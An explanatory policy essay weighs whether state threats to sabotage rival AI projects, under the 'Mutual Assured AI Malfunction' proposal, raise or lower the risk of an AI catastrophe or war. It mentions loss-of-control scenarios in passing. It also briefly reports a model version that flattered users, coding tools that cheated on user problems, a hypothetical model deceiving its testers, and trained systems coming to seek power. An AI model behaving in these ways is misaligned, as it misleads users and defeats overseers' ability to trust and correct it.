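# Do Sabotage Threats Against Rival AI Projects Raise or Lower the Risk of an AI Catastrophe?

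## What sabotage threats are and the two ways they change AI risk

A sabotage threat is one state's stated or understood readiness to damage another state's advanced artificial intelligence (AI) project. The damage could range from hidden tampering with software to a missile strike on a data centre. Policy researchers discuss these threats because they expect future AI systems to shift military power between states, and many fear that such a system could escape human control. A threat might delay or prevent a rival's development of a dangerous system. It might also push the rival to work faster, in secret and with less care, which would make any resulting system more dangerous. Researchers disagree about which effect is larger.

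The debate took its present shape in March 2025, when *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) for a standoff in which each great power refrains from seeking dominance through AI because it expects rivals to sabotage any attempt.

### What an AI project consists of

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build a leading AI system. They first collect and clean a vast amount of text, images and other data. Then, in pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process that data for weeks or months. Each time the neural network makes a mistake, software adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it. These strengths, called "weights", are the finished product, so anyone with a copy of them has the model. Developers then refine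 the model with smaller sets of examples and feedback on its answers, which takes less computing and more labour. Finally, they join it to other software so that people can use it. According to the report, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The equipment costs more. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) refers to billions of dollars' worth of hardware.

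A project of this kind therefore depends on chips, buildings, electricity, cooling, skilled people and a long computation that has to run properly. A hostile state could interfere with any of these. It could block the supply of chips, steal the weights, recruit an insider, corrupt the training process, or disable or destroy the data centre. Large data centres are hard to hide or bury, which makes the leading projects easy targets for now. This may change if training is spread across several sites, leaving an attacker no single point to hit. The same safety report notes that developers have become better at doing this.

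### Superintelligence and the ways it could go wrong

The projects at issue might produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a system could be misaligned, which means that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Misalignment is different from loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop the system. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but developers may also keep control of a misaligned one if their safety measures are good enough. Research to prevent misalignment and safeguards to contain it both take time, which a hurried project lacks.

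Some definitions of loss of control are stricter than others. Uuk and colleagues apply the term once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* keeps it for systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that losing control of an AI system is not the same as losing the ability to shape the world, and that authors often imply that one leads to the other without showing how. The outcome that matters most here is an AI catastrophe, meaning harm on a global scale from an AI system that its makers cannot control or that behaves against their intent. Deaths in a war over AI are counted separately.

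Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about a route to superintelligence they call "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out all AI research and design their own successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works at 100 times human pace. Even if these copies sped research up only tenfold, they would fit a decade of progress into a year. People would struggle to follow what the systems were doing and could not safely rehearse the later stages. Hendrycks and his colleagues write that, even with the best existing safeguards, losing control of a full-speed recursion would be "highly likely and the default".

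### The MAIM proposal

The three authors came from AI safety, business and government contracting, not the academic study of deterrence. In *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) introduced them as Dan Hendrycks, its director; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI.

The argument begins with a state that watches a rival start a recursion. If the rival loses control of the process, everyone is in danger, including the watching state. If the rival keeps control, it may gain a "strategic monopoly", meaning weapons and technology so far ahead that even a nuclear arsenal no longer protects other states. Both outcomes threaten the watching state's survival, so it will try to disable the project before it finishes. The rival can foresee this, so it has reason not to start. The name is modelled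 on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

The idea of using force against a data centre is older than MAIM. In his 2023 *TIME* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote that states inside the agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside it built one. In that plan, force upholds a ban that applies to everyone, including the enforcers, whereas MAIM can start without a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary moratorium would hold, since militaries want the capabilities it would forbid. They also reject a national crash programme to build superintelligence first, which a US congressional commission had recommended in 2024, because they expect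 China to attack it rather than wait for the result.

In place of a single drastic blow they describe an escalation ladder, a series of steps that a state could climb one at a time:

| Step | What the attacking state does |
|---|---|
| Spying | Gathers information on the rival's staff, communications and facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Steals weights, or secretly degrades training runs and hardware |
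| Open cyberattack | Disables data centres or their power supply, or deletes code |
| Physical strike | Attacks data centres or power plants with weapons |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks many data centres, or threatens targets unrelated to AI |

According to the MAIM proposal, physical strikes will probably prove unnecessary. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds more extreme steps, including assassinating leading scientists and detonating nuclear weapons at high altitude, which would wreck electronics across a continent. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also separates two claims that readers of the proposal had confused. The descriptive claim is that states will behave as MAIM describes, whether or not anybody recommends it. The normative claim is that a MAIM standoff is the safest available path, and that states should work to bring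 it about and keep it stable. A person could accept the first claim and reject the second.

Hendrycks and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about the descriptive claim. In their abstract, they write that MAIM already describes the AI powers' position, but in their executive summary, they write that those powers are only approaching it. Delaney breaks the claim into steps, taking the United States as the leader and China as its rival. For the claim to hold, China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, China must then attack, and the United States must back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney estimates about a one-in-four chance that all these steps hold and delay AI development by at least six months.

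As part of their normative claim, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states tell each other which acts would provoke sabotage. The main example of such a red line is starting a recursion. States should also improve their means of cyberattack so that they need not resort to missiles, put large data centres far from cities, and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments. They should agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other's retaliation. Inspections would help states tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will eventually give way to a slow recursion under international supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement on sharing the benefits.

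### Denial, punishment and the threat that leaves something to chance

Deterrence means discouraging an act by making its expected outcome worse for whoever attempts it. *Refining MAIM*, written by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, describes two kinds. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as when a state arms its ally so that an invasion would not succeed. Deterrence by punishment threatens further harm, such as economic sanctions, that would leave even a successful invader worse off.

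Most steps on the MAIM ladder deter by denial. A state that expects saboteurs to ruin its training run has less reason to pay for one. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that this works even if nobody knows who the saboteur is. They add that MAIM relies on pre-emption, before the rival has attacked anyone, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation. The top steps of the ladder deter by punishment, through threats against cities, ports or power grids that have nothing to do with AI. Abecassis warns that a state might have to fall back on these threats if its sabotage could only delay a rival.

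Carrying out a threat this severe would hurt the threatener too, perhaps fatally, so the other side may not believe it. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres would invite nuclear war, and the rival may guess that a government threatening to do so will back down. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem in the nuclear setting. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) describes a way round it, the "threat that leaves something to chance". The threatener does something that makes war more likely, through accident, panic, misreading or a chain of reactions, so that nobody fully controls the outcome. Schelling's example is two people in a rowing boat. If one says "row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other will not believe it. If the first starts to rock the boat, both are in real danger, and the other can end it by rowing.

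In Schelling's definition of brinkmanship, the brink is a curved slope that grows steeper, not a cliff edge where a leader stands safely and chooses whether to jump. A person on the slope may slip despite every effort and drag the adversary down too. On this view, a limited attack causes direct damage and also raises the chance of a much larger war. A strike on one data centre would do both, and the risk of a larger war might frighten the rival more than the damage.

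Schelling also distinguished a threat meant to stop someone from starting from a threat meant to make someone act or cease. The second kind is harder to use because the threatener often has to start inflicting harm and continue until the other side complies. If the harm is too great, disaster may come before the other side has had time to respond. Threatening to sabotage an AI project already under way is a threat of this second kind, which is one reason to escalate slowly. Slow escalation is still dangerous. Schelling observed that a state that gets through one such crisis without war has learned little about the odds, just like someone who survives a single round of Russian roulette. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, an article in the journal *International Security*, adds leaders' emotions to accidents and machinery as a source of chance.

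### The threat, the attack and the preparations against it

A sabotage threat, an attack, and the target state's efforts to protect itself can occur separately, though arguments about sabotage often treat them as one. A threat may work so well that no attack follows. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that the threat alone could be enough to keep AI progress slow. Attacks can also come without any stated threat, and a nervous government may start to hide and fortify its projects before anyone has threatened them.

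Each of the three can slow a project. A threat does so if it makes leaders give up the methods most likely to provoke an attack. An attack causes damage, and the delay depends on how quickly engineers can repair it. Preparations slow a project because they are expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, at a total cost of several hundred billion dollars.

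Each can also make the finished system more dangerous. Leaders who fear an attack may rush to finish first and cut testing that would have found a fault. Tampering may leave flaws in a model that its developers never discover. Secrecy and fortification keep out inspectors and outside safety researchers as well as spies, and money spent on fortification is not available for safeguards. A threat without an attack would produce the rush but not the tampering, so evidence about the effect of one of the three does not settle the effect of another.

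### Two effects on risk

First, a sabotage threat can affect whether and when a rival's project finishes. It may make the project less likely to reach dangerous capability, or at least less likely to get there first. Second, a threat can affect the risk per system, which is the chance that an advanced AI system causes a catastrophe if someone builds it. The threat may raise that risk by making the rival hurried and secretive, but it could also lower it if the rival responds by avoiding the most hazardous methods, as advocates of MAIM hope.

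People ultimately care about total risk, the chance of an AI catastrophe from any project. This depends on both how likely each project is to finish and how dangerous its system would be, so neither effect determines total risk by itself. A threat can delay a project by several years and still do harm if the project finishes anyway and the delay has made it far less safe. If a project is very unlikely to finish, a threat that makes it reckless may do little harm.

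Sabotage threats also affect the risk from projects other than the one threatened. When one project falls behind, its competitors gain, and the threatening state or a third country may finish first instead. Total risk then depends on how careful that competitor is, and on whether a larger lead over its rivals makes it take more care or just continue as before. If the threats are mutual, every leading project is under pressure both to hide its work and to hurry.

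The risk of war has to be counted separately, because including it would distort the estimate of AI risk. Barnett and Scher rate a world of mutual sabotage threats as a middling risk for loss of control and a high risk for war. They rate a world much like the present, with light regulation and private companies racing each other, as a high risk for loss of control and a middling one for war. On their ratings, a policy of threats could lower the chance of an AI catastrophe and still cause more deaths than it prevented.

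## The case that sabotage threats lower total risk

Supporters of MAIM argue that states that do not threaten each other's projects will race to build superintelligence and accept dangers they would otherwise refuse. Much of their case comes from Hendrycks and Khoja's (2025) reply to critics, published six months after the original proposal. Khoja thinks the reply is perhaps a better case for AI deterrence than the proposal was.

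### The race they expect without deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues expect officials in an AI race to reason like people who said "better dead than Red" during the Cold War, meaning that they would rather risk nuclear war than lose to the Soviet Union. If falling behind seems unacceptable, officials may "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this passage in their argument against racing, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The danger also grows with the number of competitors. If two projects each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 19%.

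The makers of the first atomic bomb had a much stricter standard. Some of them worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton held that the first test should not go ahead if the chance of this was higher than three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times that limit. Compton's colleagues could also check their risk with calculations from nuclear physics, whereas estimates of AI risk are personal judgements. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. Hubinger's figure covers AI in general, not a single project.

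A race raises the risk per system partly because it leaves less time for research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) illustrate this in *Against racing to AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field.) If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with the systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them, so they know less about safety at every level. Testing also loses much of its value, since a warning that the next model is dangerous helps only a developer who can stop.

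States might not race even without deterrence. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI was under way, since governments were investing relatively little in leading systems, researchers still moved between rival companies and countries, and many developers published their models' weights. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still found little sign in China's public statements or conduct that it was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Hendrycks has said he is describing a situation that might arise later, once more officials believe AI will soon be very powerful. If that situation never arises, there is much less danger for deterrence to remove.

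### A stalemate that postpones superintelligence

Supporters say the most direct benefit of sabotage threats is delay, because they discourage attempts to build superintelligence. If the threats are mutual, the threatening state has to hold back too, which is why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count MAIM as a form of racing. When both sides slow down, neither gives a competitor an advantage, and anyone is less likely to build superintelligence soon.

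Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show what might persuade a state to hold back. Two states each choose whether to race. Higher numbers mean better outcomes for a given state, and only the order of the numbers matters.

| What the state and its rival do | Value according to supporters of racing | Value after counting the dangers of a race | Value after also doubting that the winner could dominate |
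|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The state races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| The state holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the first column of values, racing is better whatever the rival does. It yields 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides end up worse off than if both had held back. In the last column, a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, partly because rivals could steal the leader's model or sabotage its project before it pulled far ahead. A credible sabotage threat might lower the value of racing alone below 3, which would make holding back strictly better as long as the rival also held back.

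However, racing is still the better reply to a rival that races, because its payoff is 1 rather than 0. A sabotage threat can therefore make mutual restraint stable, but it cannot produce restraint between states that each expect the other to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that MAIM works only if the main decision-makers already think their rivals consider advanced AI dangerous enough to justify an attack. As in nuclear crises, there may always be someone who does not realize this.

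Supporters do not expect rivalry to end. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks suggests that it could shift to robotics, drones and the manufacture of AI chips. He says the United States and the Soviet Union kept competing after each had given up hope of a nuclear monopoly. The parallel is imperfect because competition to make better AI chips would also make superintelligence easier to build.

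That weakness limits how long the stalemate could last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to slow AI progress, not stop it. Saboteurs can disable a data centre, but they cannot easily prevent better algorithms and chips, which reduce the computing that a dangerous system requires. Eventually a project may not need a large data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the arrangement is temporary, and hope it holds for some years until states can move to one they can verify. The delay reduces the chance of a catastrophe in those years. It reduces the risk from each system only if researchers use the time to make AI safer, or if governments use it to pass laws and build institutions, which they cannot do quickly.

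### Steering a rival towards safer methods

A threat might also help when it causes little or no delay. Hendrycks and Khoja imagine a rival determined to build superintelligence whatever the consequences. If other states threaten its project mainly when it starts an intelligence recursion, the rival has a reason to choose another method. It might, for instance, keep people in charge of research decisions and have them examine each new model before it helps design the next. The project might be just as likely to finish, but its system would be less dangerous.

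In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks reserves sabotage for developments that could suddenly change the balance of power, such as an AI that can locate nuclear submarines or a recursion that could produce superintelligence within a year. He says that an AI with expert knowledge of viruses would probably not give one great power reason to sabotage another. Such a system is most useful to terrorists, so the great powers share an interest in keeping it from them.

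How much this steering helps depends on how much of the danger lies in the recursion itself. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The second half of the rise in capability takes about the last three months but accounts for three-quarters of the accumulated hazard. On these numbers, the chance of catastrophe in the first half would be about 29%. The figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and assumed that the risk is concentrated near the end. But if the danger is concentrated in one short stage, a threat aimed at that stage could remove much of it.

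The threat can steer a rival toward the safer method only if the rival thinks that method can still give it most of what it wants. Other states must also be able to tell the two methods apart, which many critics doubt. And the rival must believe those states will leave it alone if it avoids the recursion. If it expects an attack either way, the threat gives it no reason to choose the safer method, and it may prefer whichever one finishes soonest.

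### Making the rival pay for protection

A state that insists on a dangerous project would have to protect it from sabotage. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, this would leave it less to spend on research and development, even if no sabotage took place. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks says American companies would have to require security clearances, fix security weaknesses in their messaging software and their senior staff's phones, and perhaps dismiss the Chinese citizens who, by his account, make up a double-digit percentage of their top researchers. He thinks keeping out a great power's spies would take many years and make the companies less competitive.

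These costs slow the project, but they may not make the finished system safer. Hendrycks and Khoja do not discuss which research would lose funding. In Gan's model, a leading AI company running at full speed uses 50% of its computing power for making its systems more capable and 5% for safety research. If protection took up another 5%, the company could free that computing power by cutting its capability work by a tenth or by ending its safety research. A company in a hurry might well end its safety research. The benefit of this mechanism therefore depends on the rival maintaining its safety budget when money is short.

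The mechanism is also a fallback, since the proposal first asks states not to fortify their projects. Hendrycks points to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries make inspection flights over each other's territory. He argues that this openness made relations more stable, and that strong secrecy around AI would make them less stable. If a rival fortifies its project anyway and refuses to negotiate or let others see it, Hendrycks and Khoja would treat this as confirmation of its hostile aims. Other states could then justify stronger action.

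### From threats to inspections and agreements

The most ambitious hope is that threats will lead to cooperation. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary governments are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect a violation and prevent it from succeeding. Governments also have little reason to set up inspections while nothing is forcing them to. A sabotage threat could give them one, because a state that fears an attack can benefit from showing that its data centres are doing ordinary work. It might agree to devices that reveal where its chips are, or to AI-assisted inspections. Once those systems exist, states could agree on more exact limits and enforce them with the threat of sabotage.

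Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate verification, which shows whether a state is keeping its promises, from enforcement, which penalizes it for breaking them. In 2025 they found few concrete proposals for enforcing an AI agreement, apart from measures familiar from other fields, such as severe economic sanctions. Sabotage could fill part of this gap. If breaking the safety rules left developers worse off than keeping them, careful developers would have an advantage over reckless ones. An enforced agreement could lower both parts of total risk by preventing the most dangerous projects and requiring better safeguards in the rest.

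Gan examines when a leading country and a follower six months behind could sustain an agreement to pause. Each would gain from a joint pause but would be tempted to advance in secret, so they have to monitor each other. The pause is worth joining only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains. Each must also have time to respond when it discovers that the other has cheated.

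In Gan's model, the time the follower would need to catch up with a leader that had stopped shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding computing power. It falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months two years later. With Gan's example figures, the agreement holds only while this time is at least 6.9 months, which lasts about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The two countries may also race instead, which remains a stable outcome throughout.

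Gan assumes that a country responds to cheating by restarting its own development, but the country could also sabotage the secret project. An attack that set the project back by several months would allow more time to respond, so the agreement might last longer. Monitoring would still be necessary, because a country has to find a secret project before it can sabotage it.

### If covert sabotage stops working

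All these benefits depend on states being able to damage a project without starting a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that states may lose this ability. A well-funded project could use many AI systems to find and repair weaknesses in its software. It could also guard its buildings and watch its staff more closely. They note that states already find it difficult to severely damage a chosen target by cyberattack, and that few cyberattacks have had a large effect in recent wars.

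If cyberattacks and covert sabotage no longer worked, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile strikes, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable. They describe a government that wrongly believes a rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. To keep its threat credible, the government considers firing missiles at the data centre, which risks a nuclear war. This could happen even if only some states lost the ability to carry out covert sabotage, since they would have few other ways to stop a rival's project.

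The threat might also fail because nobody believed it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They think a government might accept the kind of risk the United States took in the Cuban missile crisis if a rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly. But a threat that was credible only at that late stage would do little to slow earlier development. By then, better chips and algorithms would also have brought superintelligence closer for everyone.

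Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also suggest that a long period of deterrence could make AI systems themselves more dangerous. Governments might train their most capable systems to watch, resist and outmanoeuvre a foreign enemy, which could encourage those systems to seek power. But governments would probably train AI to serve their own interests anyway, so the added danger may be small, and deterrence would also give safety researchers more time. They conclude that the net effect on misalignment is unclear, and so is whether deterrence or a race carries more nuclear risk. They still think deterrence is worth considering, especially if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's dominance was close.

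### Why a threatened state might not take more risks

The case for MAIM may contradict itself. Its supporters argue that fear of losing makes officials accept more danger, but a sabotage threat gives them another reason to fear losing, and therefore to hurry.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that mutual vulnerability weakens every state's bid for dominance. If they are right, officials would have less reason to gamble on an unsafe system. They would take that gamble because they thought a rival was about to dominate them, but if saboteurs can stop the rival too, a state can hold back without being defeated. Hendrycks and Khoja think that states would prefer this stalemate to an all-out race, and they do not believe that a state would continue regardless of the consequences once it foresaw how its rivals would respond.

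This answer is strongest when both sides are equally exposed. If one country can hide or protect its projects better than the other, the more exposed country again faces a rival that might win. Hendrycks and Khoja recognise this danger, suggesting that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

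Hendrycks and his co-authors offer little evidence of how governments behave under a threat of this kind. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but only to illustrate pre-emption, and they do not discuss how Iran responded. Hendrycks's interview with Frazier and colleagues contains another possible answer, though he does not present it as one. He says that people exaggerate the conflict between safety and competitiveness, since testing a chatbot for dangerous misuse takes about a week and the safeguards are fairly easy to add. If safety always took so little work, a hurried developer would gain little by neglecting it. But Hendrycks adds that the trade-off could become sharper with AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. He and his co-authors expect even the best existing safeguards to fail in a full-speed recursion.

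The hardest case for Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is a state that decides to run a recursion in secret. The threat gives the state a reason to avoid being caught, and it may prefer hiding the project to giving it up. Hendrycks and Khoja would respond to a defiant state with gradual escalation, which begins only after other states have noticed the project. If nobody noticed, the state would face no escalation, and no outsider could check its safeguards.

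## The case that sabotage threats raise total risk

MAIM's critics doubt that a threat of sabotage would persuade a determined state to stop its project, and they think the threat could make the state's work more dangerous. Much of this criticism comes from RAND, a nonprofit American policy research organisation, where a few people wrote most of it. Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr both helped write RAND's first response to the proposal, and each has since developed the argument further. Because they worked together, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent critics would be.

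### Why a threatened state might carry on

That first response, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), appeared in March 2025, the same month as the proposal. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that halting an AI programme would entail "essentially the same costs" as an attack by a rival, since the state loses the programme in both cases. Carrying on then looks better than stopping, because it only risks a loss that stopping makes certain.

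Suppose, for illustration, that a finished project would be worth 100 units to a state, an abandoned or ruined one would be worth nothing, and trying uses up 10 units of resources whether or not it succeeds. The state gains on average if its chance of finishing is above 10%, so saboteurs would need more than a 90% chance of success to deter it. That threshold falls to 60% if successful sabotage would also punish the state with 50 units of other damage, perhaps by wrecking a power grid.

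The comparison is weaker if stopping means giving up less than the whole programme. Under MAIM, a state mainly has to give up an intelligence recursion. It could keep its data centres, staff and commercial products, and hope that its rivals would hold back too. Rehman and colleagues' argument applies best to a government that thinks only superintelligence is worth having.

A threat may therefore fail, and Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, gives a reason why it might also do harm. A country that reaches superintelligence before its enemy attacks could use its new power to prevent the attack. Speed then becomes a defence, which Mazarr says gives each side something like a veto over the other's threat. In the example without punishment, a state with a 20% chance of finishing expects to gain 10 units, or 30 if hurrying doubles that chance.

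Mazarr also says that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This partly conflicts with the complaint that threats encourage haste. A threat encourages haste only when a state thinks an attack is possible but still finds its project worth attempting. In the example without punishment, that holds for any chance of sabotage up to 90%, because the prize is worth ten times the cost of trying for it.

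A state may also race while making threats. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford thinks China's leaders would be inclined to do both if they feared American domination. The United States would then have to choose between continuing to race, at the risk of Chinese strikes, and negotiating a slower pace for both countries. Wildeford thinks conceding some AI development would be better for the United States than war. If American leaders disagreed, both countries would be racing under threat of attack.

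Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who expect threats to slow AI development, think that sabotage or a missile strike could stop work in a data centre almost at once. Whether a rival could stop a dash for superintelligence in time depends partly on how long the dangerous stage lasts. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis has argued that a recursion could take only days or weeks, whereas in most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. If it took weeks, a state might finish before its rival understood what was happening and agreed on a response. A dash would probably fail if it took years, because the rival would have many chances to interrupt.

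### From a threat to an accident

Haste is dangerous only if it changes how people build and test a system. It takes four steps to get from a sabotage threat to an AI catastrophe, and none of these critics sets out all of them.

A sabotage threat first raises risk by giving a project a deadline that its rival sets. The project has to finish before the rival decides to attack, not just before the rival finishes, and that decision may depend on a spy's report that the project's leaders never see. Mazarr comes close to making this point when he says that a side can escape the threat by finishing first. The project's leaders would probably hurry most during the recursion itself, though this is an inference that Mazarr does not make. MAIM's main red line makes an attack most likely at that stage, which is also when MAIM's supporters expect mistakes to be most dangerous.

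The next step in the argument is that haste leads to less testing, and the best evidence for it comes from business. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In one of them, Miles Brundage describes how competition was affecting AI companies by 2025. Companies gave outsiders a few days to a few weeks to test a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held a model back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if others did.

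Brundage accepts that part of the change came from companies getting better at testing. But if better testing explained all of it, we would expect them to have fixed more of the known or easily discovered faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and several companies' coding tools cheated on problems users gave them.

Rendall and colleagues expect a race between states to have similar effects. Such a race would also make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. But they and Brundage are writing about competition, so extending their arguments to sabotage threats is an inference. A sabotage threat could have a stronger effect, because a company that releases a product late can still sell it, while a state whose project is destroyed may have nothing. The effect could be weaker if governments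 fear losing control of an AI system more than companies do.

Secrecy is the third link. The most direct statement that threats encourage it appears in Mazarr's essay, but ChatGPT wrote it. Mazarr asked the chatbot to summarise the essay's strategy, and quotes with approval its answer that threats of disruption risk "encouraging secrecy, arms racing, and crisis instability". In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps describes a possible future in which AI development is slow and fragmented, developers work in secret without shared standards, and their systems fail unpredictably. A sabotage threat that delayed projects without stopping them might produce a similar future.

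None of these papers explains how secrecy would lead a project to miss a fault, but it could do so by limiting who can check the work. A hidden project cannot send its model to independent testers, publish its methods for others to criticise or hire whomever it likes. It could bring in reviewers with security clearances, but there would be fewer of them, and they would answer to the government that wants the project finished.

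The fourth link, reluctance to pause, is entirely an inference. If engineers discover that a model has been deceiving its testers, the safe response is to stop and find out why. In an ordinary race, a month's pause shortens the project's lead by a month. Under a sabotage threat, it also gives the rival another month to find and attack the project, so its leaders may tell the engineers to carry on. The incentive reverses if the rival can see the pause and believes it, because a project that has stopped is a less urgent target. The threat is therefore most likely to discourage pauses when neither side can see much of the other's work.

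Threats could also raise total risk by changing which project finishes first. Rendall and colleagues warn that developers who are willing to ignore safety may reach superintelligence first. They cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them led by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these could probably not afford to build a leading system. Among the rest, a slow, open project would be easier to interrupt than a quick, secret one. Sabotage would then stop careful developers more often than reckless ones, even if it made no individual project less safe.

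The evidence is strongest for the link between competition and shorter testing, and weakest for the first step of the argument, where the critics have to guess how a government would behave if it expected an attack. Formal race models and the history of nuclear programmes are more relevant to that question than the practices of AI companies.

### War as a second danger

An attack on an AI project could kill many people even if no AI system went wrong. Rehman and colleagues feared that MAIM would produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They expected each side to watch the other obsessively without knowing when the critical moment had arrived. Mazarr argues that this moment would be hard to identify because superintelligence will probably emerge through a thousand small steps. A government that had promised to attack in time might therefore attack too early, or destroy a project that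 posed no danger.

Retaliation might widen the conflict. Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues deals with preventive attacks, in which a state strikes a rival's AI project now because it fears what the rival could do later. Threatening the attacker's own AI projects might not deter such an attack. A state that is losing the race might welcome the exchange, since it would lose the weaker programme and destroy the stronger one, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for an opponent's queen. The leading state would therefore have to threaten something its rival valued more than its AI projects. Threats of retaliation work even less well against covert attacks, because the attacker may expect to go unidentified.

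If both states have nuclear weapons, the weaker one can keep raising the stakes. James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, compares an intense crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome may win even if its army is weaker. Fearon is not writing specifically about strikes on data centres, but a government that thought its survival depended on an AI project, or on stopping one, might accept a very high risk of nuclear war.

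Fearon thinks a government would usually be wrong to believe that a rival's AGI would leave it defenceless. To do that to a nuclear power, AGI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all the country's weapons or a perfect defence against them. In a first strike, thousands of steps would have to work without a realistic rehearsal, against submarines, mobile launchers and decoys. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because an enemy could smuggle in small nuclear devices along drug-trafficking routes. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon does not expect AGI to change that, and concludes that fear of a rival's lead does not justify a preventive attack.

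Fearon's argument does not reduce the other fear behind MAIM, that a rival will lose control of its system. Fearon has no settled view on whether AI systems could threaten global security on their own. Leaders may also continue to fear domination despite Fearon's argument because, as Mueller points out, they act on what they believe a rival's AI can do.

Mueller worries that small, covert attacks, which look cheap and safe to the attacker, can grow into a larger war. Still, Mueller sees strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident, and thinks leaders tend to avoid large risks they recognise. Mueller also suggests that China may not want to sabotage American projects, because it could instead let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then steal the results and try to put them to better use.

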